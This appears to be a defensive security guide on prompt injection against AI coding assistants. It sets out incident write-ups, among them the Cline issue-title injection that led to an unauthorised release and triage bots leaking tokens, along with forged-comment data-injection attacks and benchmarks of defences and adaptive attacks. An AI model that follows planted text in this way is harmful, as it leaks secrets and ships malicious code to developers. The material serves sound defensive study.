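Researchers also argue that the dialog offers no real choice. Gal Weizman of Forever Security says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". His company had found that a file in a project could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into Claude Desktop, Codex and Visual Studio Code. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports, citing Workspace Trust, but Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's. If both reports described the same flaw, Anthropic's reviewers disagree about what trust covers.

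Weizman's "everyone" is an impression, not a measurement. Whether an untrusted project is usable depends on the product. Snowflake's CoCo Desktop supports his point, because it blocks chat in an untrusted folder. But Gemini CLI's safe mode keeps the assistant available, ignores the project's settings and servers, and asks before every tool call. Zed, a code editor, opens every new project in a restricted mode and doesn't start the project's servers until the user approves them. Vendors can therefore offer a useful option between full trust and none, and Claude Code's older dialog came close to doing so.

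For now, it makes sense to follow Datadog's recommendation and treat trusting a project like running its setup script. A developer who wouldn't run the script on their own machine shouldn't accept the trust dialog there either.

### A procedure for unfamiliar code

1. Open the project in a disposable environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that holds no valuable credentials. Put it in a new folder of its own, never in Downloads. Avoid placing it inside a folder that is already trusted, since Gemini CLI, for example, can extend trust to every subfolder.

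2. Read the files that can start programs before starting the assistant, using the code-hosting website or a plain text viewer. Start with `.mcp.json` and the `.claude`, `.codex` and `.gemini` folders, including `.claude/settings.local.json`, which is meant for personal settings but which an attacker can commit. Then check `.vscode` and `.devcontainer` for tasks that run automatically. Look for commands, hooks, environment settings, pre-approved tools and unfamiliar web addresses.

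3. Read the instruction files, the README and every script that the setup notes mention. Be suspicious of anything that downloads text and runs it, changes the assistant's settings, or tells the assistant to get around a prompt or sandbox. The assistant is a poor judge of whether a project is safe to open. The AI Now Institute built a demonstration attack on Claude Code and Codex that worked while they were examining code for vulnerabilities.

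4. Decline trust if the product has a usable restricted mode. Otherwise, accept only inside the disposable environment, and leave permission prompts and the sandbox on.

5. Repeat the second and third steps for any changed files before pulling new commits or switching to someone else's branch. The assistant may not ask again.

Datadog publishes a search that lists many of these settings, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project is safe. A reviewer who misses even one hiding place can miss an attack. Using a disposable environment therefore matters more than reading through the project, and a developer with little time should keep the first step and shorten the others.

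If the assistant ran on the developer's own machine, deleting the project afterwards may not remove everything. Tenable found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm searches the home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor, Codex and other assistants, and adds a hook so that it runs again with each session. Mitiga demonstrated a hook that changed Claude Code's record of its MCP servers so that their traffic passed through an attacker. The developer should check these files, where `~` stands for the home folder:

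| File | What to look for |
|---|---|
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | New hooks, allowed commands or environment settings, especially a new address for model traffic |
| `~/.claude.json` | MCP servers the developer didn't add, changed server addresses, and folders that no longer need trust |
| `~/.codex/config.toml` | New servers, commands or model providers, looser sandbox or approval settings, and old trusted projects |
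| `~/.gemini/settings.json` and `~/.gemini/trustedFolders.json` | New servers or hooks, and trusted parent folders |
| Instruction files in the home folder and in Downloads | Text the developer didn't write |

An unexplained change in any of them is a reason to stop using the assistant on that machine. Forever advises anyone who finds a planted instruction file to assume their login token has leaked and to replace it. If a hook, server or malicious package has run, the developer should treat the whole computer as compromised and replace its credentials from a clean computer. The assistant's session record can't rule this out, because a program that starts before the first prompt may leave no trace in it.

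## Running an assistant in automated repository workflows

Many projects also run coding assistants on a build server, where the assistants label new issues or review pull requests without a developer starting them. On GitHub, a project sets this up with a workflow, a file that lists jobs to run after an event such as a new issue. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary machine that GitHub deletes afterwards. GitHub gives the job a token for the repository, and the workflow file can limit what the token allows. The job may also receive secrets, such as the key for a model or the credentials for publishing a release.

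An assistant on a runner lacks several protections that a developer's own machine offers. On a public project, an outsider can keep opening issues until an injection works. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who opens 20 issues has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the workflow has to approve the assistant's tools in advance. The assistant may also be able to access credentials that can publish software to every user, even if they belong to a different job. Deleting local files does less harm, because the runner holds only a copy of the project.

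### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude analysed every new issue. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger this workflow and that Claude could run shell commands in it.

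*Clinejection*, by security researcher Adnan Khan, describes a flaw he found in a workflow that copied an issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Khan tested the flaw on his own copy of the repository, using a title with instructions to install a package he controlled, and Claude installed it in every attempt. A package can run a script during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code before it ran.

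The triage job's token could only read code and change issues, but the job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. GitHub uses this cache to store downloaded dependencies between runs. An attacker with code running in the triage job could evict the genuine entries and replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because Cline used the same publisher accounts and npm package for both kinds of release.

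| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three more attempts to reach Cline, the last on 7 February, bring no substantive reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests to Khan that someone has altered the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials |
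| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 Pacific time | Someone uses an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |
| 17 February, about 11:30 | Cline has released a clean version, 2.4.0, and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated; it also revokes the token |

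Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. It checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. Anyone replacing leaked credentials should therefore test that the old ones no longer work, as Cline now does.

The unauthorised version contained the same program as before, plus an installation script that added OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that the editor extensions were unaffected. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), judged the impact low, partly because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords.

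Neither Khan nor Rizwan gives a download count. The security company StepSecurity put it at roughly 4,000 over the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated builds can also download packages, so the number of affected developers may be lower. Khan's earlier warning about "millions of developers" concerned the editor extension, whose tokens Cline had successfully replaced.

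Khan's and Cline's accounts agree on the flaw, the dates and the token mistake. It is less certain that the attacker obtained the token through the triage assistant. Khan reproduced only the injection, and he calls the triage workflow the most obvious route but doesn't claim proof. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that no one has publicly confirmed the method. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test material before he published his account and used it against the triage workflow. That conclusion fits the failures in the nightly jobs, so the triage assistant is the most likely route.

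Cline has since removed its triage assistants and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm token with a system in which GitHub confirms to npm which workflow is publishing. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but it wouldn't stop an attacker whose code was already running inside the publishing job, so removing the cache from those jobs was at least as important.

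### How triage and review assistants have leaked secrets

Two months before the Cline release, the security company Aikido had warned about the same kind of workflow in Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which describes a test on the workflow that Google used to triage issues for Gemini CLI. An outsider's issue text went into the prompt, the model followed the instructions in it, and the assistant edited the issue so that its public text contained the job's access tokens. The assistant could run only a few approved commands, but the leak needed only the one that edited issues. Aikido ran the test in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days.

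Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this flaw, though it names none of them and sells a scanner for such workflows. The GitHub integrations for Claude Code and Codex normally run only for people with write access to the repository, but each has an option to let anyone trigger it. With that option on in Claude Code, Aikido could almost always leak a powerful token, even when the workflow did not put the outsider's text in the prompt, because Claude fetched the text itself. Daelman's advice to keep untrusted text out of prompts therefore helps less than his advice to restrict the assistant's tools.

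In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, assisted by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed similar leaks in products from three vendors under the name "Comment and Control". The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Product | Where the attacker wrote | What the assistant exposed | Vendor's response |
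|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Credentials, as a "security finding" or in the job's log | Anthropic blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A full API key | Google added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot's coding assistant | A hidden comment in an issue | Secrets from the runner | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation |

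The Copilot attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, but the other two started automatically. Guan argues that Anthropic's and Google's fixes did not address the cause, because the assistants kept more tools than their work required. He did not test a full attack after Anthropic's fix, so his argument rests on the design. It seems sound, since a reviewer that can run commands has many ways to read a secret, and blocking one command removes only one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that none of the vendors published an advisory, so teams using older versions had no notice.

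*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) shows how an attacker could take over a repository using a token that can only change issues. Many projects had copied Anthropic's official example of a triage workflow, which let anyone trigger Claude. Claude posted a public summary of each run, and an outsider could get the token into that summary, then use it to edit an issue in which a maintainer had asked Claude for help. A different workflow, with full write access, would then process the edited issue as the maintainer's request.

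RyotaK also found that the check for write access let through any GitHub App, an automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic's own repository for the integration ran a workflow with this weakness, so an attacker could have changed the code that other projects download. Anthropic fixed the check within four days. It later turned off the public summaries, made Claude ignore text edited after the workflow starts, and removed secrets from the commands that Claude runs. Version 1.0.94 includes the fixes, but RyotaK still advises against letting people without write access trigger Claude Code. He says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass its permission system.

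In August the security company Novee presented further flaws in workflows for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue from an outsider could compromise a workflow. In the Codex case, the assistant that read the issue could leave a file with instructions for a second assistant, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The vendors have released fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

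### CVE-2026-47751: settings from the contributor's branch

Unlike the other findings, CVE-2026-47751 does not depend on a model following planted text. An outsider opened a pull request containing an `.mcp.json` file. When a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, or the workflow started automatically, Anthropic's GitHub Action copied the contributor's branch onto the runner and approved every MCP server the branch defined. The runner then started the outsider's program, which could read the job's secrets. In the TrustFall tests, the same kind of file starts a program on a developer's machine, but the developer at least sees a trust dialog.

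NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version, while Tenable, the security company that reported the flaw in February 2026, lists 1.0.78 in *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution*. The difference doesn't matter for a project that uses 1.0.94 or later. Before Claude starts, the Action now replaces the `.claude` folder and `.mcp.json` with the versions from the pull request's target branch. NVD's description mentions only those two, so the fix may not cover instruction files elsewhere in the repository.

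Tenable received confirmation of a fix on 24 March, but the public advisory was not published until 10 June. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), projects that follow the Action's moving version label received the fix automatically, while those pinned to an older version have to update. For more than two months, teams that had pinned the Action had no advisory prompting them to update.

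The flaw's severity score is only 5.3 out of 10, with a low rating for its direct effect on the vulnerable system and a high rating for its effect on other systems. The second rating matters more for a project whose runner holds a deployment key.

### Two designs for the same triage job

A project might want an assistant to give each new issue one of five labels and mark duplicates. In a single-job design, the assistant reads the issue, runs commands and changes the repository with a write token. In a split design, the assistant's job has read-only access and no publishing or write credentials. It outputs only a small record, such as `{"label": "bug", "duplicate_of": 398}`. Ordinary code in a separate job checks that the label is one of the five and that issue 398 exists, then applies the result. That code takes the number of the issue to change from GitHub's event, never from the assistant's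 record.

| What the planted text asks for | Single job with a write token | Split jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label or a false duplicate | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Changes to other people's issues | Succeeds | The checking job ignores it |
| Publication of the write token | Can succeed through a comment, an edit or a log | The assistant's job has no such token |
| A comment linking to malware | Succeeds | Fails, because the record has no field for text |
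| Altered files in a shared cache | Depends on the cache's permissions | Depends on the cache's permissions |

The table assumes that the injection has fully succeeded, so the advantage of the split design doesn't depend on the model resisting it. The design keeps untrusted text away from the power to act. The last row shows why the split alone isn't enough. Cline's triage token couldn't change code either, but the attacker could still have reached the release job through the cache.

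The checking job also has to handle the record as data. If it pastes the assistant's output into a shell command, an attacker may be able to run code in the job that holds the write token. Daelman therefore recommends treating the output as untrusted code.

Reviewing pull requests is harder to restrict, because a useful review contains free text. Planted text may lead the assistant to praise bad code, insert a link or include a secret, as happened in Claude Code Security Review. Limiting the review to one comment of fixed length and removing links would reduce the damage. The project should also require a person's approval to merge, and keep secrets out of the job so that the assistant can't leak them.

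GitHub offers a ready-made version of the split design, GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the assistant will try to misuse whatever access it has. By default, the assistant runs in an isolated environment with read-only GitHub tools, a list of permitted network addresses and what GitHub calls "0 secrets". A separate component adds the model's key to the assistant's requests, so the assistant never handles the key. The assistant stages its proposed changes, and a later job with narrow permissions applies them. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that these workflows ignore pull requests from forks (other people's copies of the repository) unless the project allows them.

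GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an automatic check, run between the two jobs, that looks for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code. This check uses a model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it as well as the assistant. The limits on which changes the assistant may request are more dependable because ordinary code enforces them. GitHub acknowledges that an assistant compromised by injection could still flood a project with pointless issues or add offensive links, even without access to secrets.

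The design is still changing. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, is a working draft. GitHub says custom steps and integrations need their own review. A project that calls Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI from an ordinary workflow gets none of these protections automatically and has to build the split itself.

### Choosing the settings

It is safest to let only people with write access trigger the workflow, which is the default for Claude Code and Codex. That rules out automatic triage of strangers' issues, so a project that wants it should use the split design. Restricting the trigger does not make the text trustworthy. If a maintainer asks Claude to review a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check, but Claude is still reading text the stranger wrote. In March, GitHub (2026) announced central rules that let an organisation decide which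 people and events can start workflows, so that a carelessly configured repository can't let anyone start them.

An assistant should load its settings from the project's main branch and treat the contributor's branch only as material to read. The riskiest trigger is `pull_request_target`, which gives a job access to the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) advises using plain `pull_request` when the job needs no secrets. Since 18 June 2026, GitHub's standard step for copying code onto a runner has blocked the common ways of fetching a fork's code under `pull_request_target`. GitHub (2026) warns that the change does not cover jobs that start from a comment or fetch the code with other commands. Many assistants start from a comment, so the change does not protect them.

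The workflow job that runs the assistant should hold no secrets except the model's API key, and preferably not even that. If it needs the key, the project should use a separate one with a low spending limit. Publishing and deployment credentials belong in a job that never runs an assistant and that waits for a person's approval. Approval alone was not enough for Cline, which had required it for production releases, because anyone with a stolen token could publish without using the release workflow.

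GitHub has closed the cache step that Khan described. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (26 June 2026) explains that jobs which outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. The rule depends on the trigger, not on what the job reads. A nightly workflow that sorts the day's new issues has a trusted trigger, so it may still have a writable cache while reading strangers' text. Release jobs should therefore download their dependencies instead of restoring them from the cache. An assistant also should not run on a permanent machine shared with other jobs, because files left by one run could influence the next, as in Novee's Codex finding.

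The project should list the outputs the assistant may produce and block all others. Labels from a fixed list are safer than comments, which are safer than code changes. Any code the assistant proposes should arrive as a pull request that a person reviews before a job with secrets runs it. The list should also cover easily overlooked outputs, such as run summaries and logs, since anyone may be able to read them on a public project.

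## Choosing a model and screening what it reads

The split workflow limits the damage when an injection succeeds. Developers can also make injections less likely to succeed by choosing a model trained to resist them and by screening outside text before the model reads it. Published attack success rates for both measures range from almost zero to almost 100%, mostly because some testers tried much harder than others.

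### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the system message outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. They trained a model on examples where these sources conflicted, and rewarded it for answering as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. The roles in Codex's prompt reflect the same idea.

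StruQ, also from 2024, puts the user's request and the outside data in separately marked fields. It trains the model on examples that have an instruction planted in the data field and a correct answer that follows only the user's request. SecAlign adds a second answer to each example, one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains the model to make the correct answer more likely relative to it. Meta-SecAlign is a later model trained this way.

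A model trained on a fixed set of examples may learn what those examples look like instead of learning whose instructions to follow. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this with AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks cover office work, banking, travel and Slack. They rewrote 48 of its attacks, keeping the attacker's goal but placing the harmful step after several ordinary tool calls in a plausible workflow. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks tool calls.

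Their own method, CoDeL (September 2026), trains a model against attacks that change during training. In each round, a search program looks for injections that still work on the current version of the model, favouring those where the model takes longest to go off course. The model then trains on these failures, and the search starts again. At each step the model earns a reward:

R = safety + progress − format penalty

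| Part | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2.00 for identifying and refusing the attack | −0.50 if the result is unclear | −8.00 if the attack succeeds |
| Progress | +1.20 for advancing the user's task | −0.15 for no progress | −2.50 for wasting the step |
| Format penalty | 0 | 0.25 for missing fields | 0.50 for output the program can't read |

A model that refuses the attack and continues the task scores 3.20. If it refuses but wastes the step, it scores −0.50, so it can't do well by abandoning every suspicious task.

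The model writes several responses to each prompt. For each part of the reward, the training program measures how far a response is above or below the average for that prompt, in standard deviations. It adds these results and rescales the sum across the batch to get the response's advantage, A. It then multiplies A by 1 + λΛ, where Λ is larger for successful attacks that took longer to show and λ sets how much this matters. Training maximises the average, over all the tokens in the responses, of

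min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the response. The clip function keeps ρ close to 1, which limits how much the model gains from a large change in one update. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its state at the start of the round, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

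Yang and colleagues chose the −8.00 penalty to make the model risk-averse, but the rescaling removes much of that effect. If a group of responses contains only refusals and successful attacks, a penalty of −1.00 would produce almost exactly the same update.

CoDeL reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and raised the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack from 63.2% to 77.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign had a lower attack success rate than CoDeL (2.5% compared with 5.1%) but completed far fewer tasks. Both models are much smaller than those in the leading coding assistants, and AgentDojo has no coding tasks. The results are therefore evidence for CoDeL as a training method, but they don't show which assistant a developer should choose.

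### Marking, detecting and filtering outside text

The easiest screen to add is extra text in the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Supabase similarly wrapped query results in warnings. All three measures depend on the model following the added text.

A detector is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google offers a proprietary detector called Model Armor. Detectors are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. But they usually judge a passage without knowing the user's task, so they can easily misjudge an ordinary-looking instruction.

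A larger model can also act as a filter. PromptArmor uses one to remove suspected injections before the assistant continues. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the attack success rate with PromptArmor ranged from 0% to 38.9%, depending on the model and the set of attacks. PromptArmor also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack, from 72.7% to 21.3% with Llama. Yang and colleagues were comparing PromptArmor with their own method, so a developer should repeat the measurement on ordinary tasks before ruling it out.

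### CodeSentinel, a screen for source code

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that uses the structure of code. It parses a file and picks out the places where an attacker can write something without breaking the program: comments, text strings, the names of variables and functions, and conspicuous blocks with little connection to the main logic. It then applies three checks, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and skips the remaining checks for anything already flagged.

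1. A pattern check looks for known phrases, invisible characters, odd punctuation and disconnected blocks.
2. A small local model measures how surprising each token is, given the text before it. CodeSentinel averages the most surprising tokens within each comment or string, because a short attack would barely affect the average for a whole file.
3. CodeSentinel replaces a suspicious piece with a neutral one and measures how much the local model's predictions change. A large change suggests that the piece was steering the answer.

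CodeSentinel removes or neutralises whatever it flags, but only in the copy that the main model reads. The files on disk stay the same.

CodeSentinel had an average F1 score of 0.80 across six families of attack, compared with 0.70 for the next best tool. F1 combines the share of planted pieces a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares were 80%, CodeSentinel would miss one planted piece in five, and one in five of its flags would be false. CodeSentinel reduced the attack success rate from 18.3% to 5.8% against GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and from 27.1% to 7.7% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the evaluation concentrated on code completion and security audits, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that try to delete files or send them out.

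The models also performed worse on cleaned code. The share of problems solved on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, fell by 6.2 percentage points. On RepoBench, which tests code completion in real repositories, exact matches fell by about a third. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the changed wording of the code, and another measure of similarity fell by only about 6 points. But wording matters for an assistant that edits files, because if CodeSentinel has renamed a function in the model's copy, an edit that uses the new name won't match the real file.

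The third check also can't distinguish hostile influence from useful influence. A comment warning that a function is unsafe to call twice should change the model's answer, but CodeSentinel might remove the comment because it does. The screen therefore suits a read-only review of a stranger's code better than everyday editing. Cheng and colleagues say it doesn't yet fully handle long sessions or attacks spread over many files.

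### What adaptive attacks did to 12 defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Attacks had succeeded at rates near zero in most of the original evaluations, but those evaluations typically used fixed lists of old attacks or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead used adaptive attacks, which are revised to get past the specific defence being tested.

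Their automated attacks repeat a cycle in which a program generates an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to generate a better one. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful attacks so far. In another, reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the attacking model. Against detectors, the program also received the detector's confidence score, which indicated when an attack was close to evading detection. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

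| Defence against injection | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% succeeded |
| StruQ | Trains on instructions planted in a data field | Every test case succeeded |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on pairs of good and bad answers | 96% succeeded |
| Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% succeeded |
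| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76% succeeded, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. Many successful attacks presented the harmful action as something the user's task required, for example by citing a company rule about deleting a tracking file. A detector that blocked every sentence like that would also block much normal text.

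The human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These percentages don't predict how often a planted issue would hijack a real assistant. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and someone posting on a public project normally can't see a private detector's score. But attackers can install the same assistant, and the same detector if it is publicly available, then test their attack privately and post only the final version. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, so a developer can use one for that purpose but shouldn't give the assistant more access because of it.

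### Defences and attacks since then

Several defences from 2026, including CoDeL, RETA and SecOPD, target adaptive attacks, which adapt to the defence in use. RETA trains the model to reason about whether an action serves the user's task, and SecOPD trains it on its own responses with more detailed feedback. Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL on two sets of adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign.

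Those results are much better than the 96% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues measured against Meta-SecAlign, but Meta-SecAlign's scores in the new tests show that much of the difference comes from weaker attacks. Measuring CoDeL's actual improvement would require the same search program or a human competition. Some newer defences also make the model refuse too often. In Yang and colleagues' tests with Llama on AgentDojo, SecOPD allowed 14.4% of attacks, and the model completed only 10.3% of ordinary tasks.

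Adaptive attacks have also become more efficient. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner, an attack program that keeps a library of strategies it has learned. Earlier search programs started from scratch for each case, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning often needed tens of thousands of queries. PIMiner picks relevant strategies from its library and revises the attack in about ten attempts per case. It can also use this library against a model it has never attacked.

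| Target model | AgentDojo, 30 cases | IPIArena, 21 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 42.9% |

IPIArena includes coding tasks, but it has so few cases that the 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents only nine successes. All three models date from 2025. PIMiner also needs feedback on whether each attempt worked, which an attacker can get from a practice copy or by watching a public repository for the assistant's response. The results matter mainly because they show that an attacker no longer needs a large research budget to adapt.

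### What developers publish about their own models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, compares models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The card gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

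| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is a real improvement on this test. The difference between companies is harder to interpret, because Anthropic published the comparison and may have trained its models against similar attacks. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol, and some assistants give routine work to a cheaper model, so a developer should check which model reads the files and web pages.

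Other tests of the same models give very different figures. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The tests differ in more than attack strength, so adaptation may not explain the whole fourteenfold gap. The coding figure is more relevant to someone choosing a coding assistant.

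Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. With Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A company that builds its own assistant on Opus 5 can't assume that its attack success rate will also be zero.

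Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than all the models in the table, and each needs its own measurement. OpenAI says Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show that Astra resists prompt injection any better.

VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.8 card says other model developers don't report separate injection rates for coding, browsing and other uses. A developer comparing newer models should look for the success rate in coding tasks, the number of attempts, whether the attacks were adaptive, and which safeguards were on. If a card leaves these out, the model's resistance is unknown, even if the card calls the model "more robust."

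### From one attempt to many

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, p is 0.2%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, for 15 attempts. The measured figure was 2.0%. Earlier cards show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one older model, and VentureBeat gives them for another.

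| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

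Rounding explains only part of the gap for Opus 5. A true single-attempt rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would give a result between 2.2% and 3.7%, which is still above 2.0%.

The most likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a benchmark has 30 situations, and the model never follows the planted text in 29 of them but follows it 6% of the time in the other. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has about a 60% chance of success in the weak situation and no chance in the rest, which averages to 2.0%. Other combinations would also fit the figures, so they don't show that Opus 5 has exactly one such weakness. But whenever the rate varies between situations, repeated attempts succeed less often on average than the formula predicts, because many of them are made in situations where the attack can't work.

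A low average may therefore hide a serious weakness. In this example, a developer whose project matches the weak situation faces a 60% risk from 15 attempts, and an attacker who finds that situation can keep using it. Attackers also learn from their failures, as PIMiner does, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The formula is good enough for a rough warning, as in the earlier example of 20 issues on a public project. A published rate measured over many attempts is better evidence than a calculation from a single attempt.

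### False facts instead of orders

Training and screening mostly target injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks, called agent data injection, that instead give the model false information about who wrote something or what has already happened. In the paper's AgentDojo tests against GPT-5.2, injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and injected data succeeded 49.1%.

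Suppose a developer asks an assistant to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an issue. An outsider has posted a comment in which part of the text is formatted to look like a separate comment from the maintainer and includes a command to run. GitHub correctly labels the whole comment with the outsider's name, but the model reads it as two comments and runs the command as the maintainer's fix. An approximate imitation can be enough because the model interprets the format by likelihood, whereas an ordinary program would reject the imitation if a single character were wrong.

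In another attack, a pull request's description contains a fake record of a tool call that returned harmless code. The model treats the review as done and merges the real, malicious code without reading it. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three showed a permission prompt, but the explanation beside it repeated the false information, so a user could easily approve the action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

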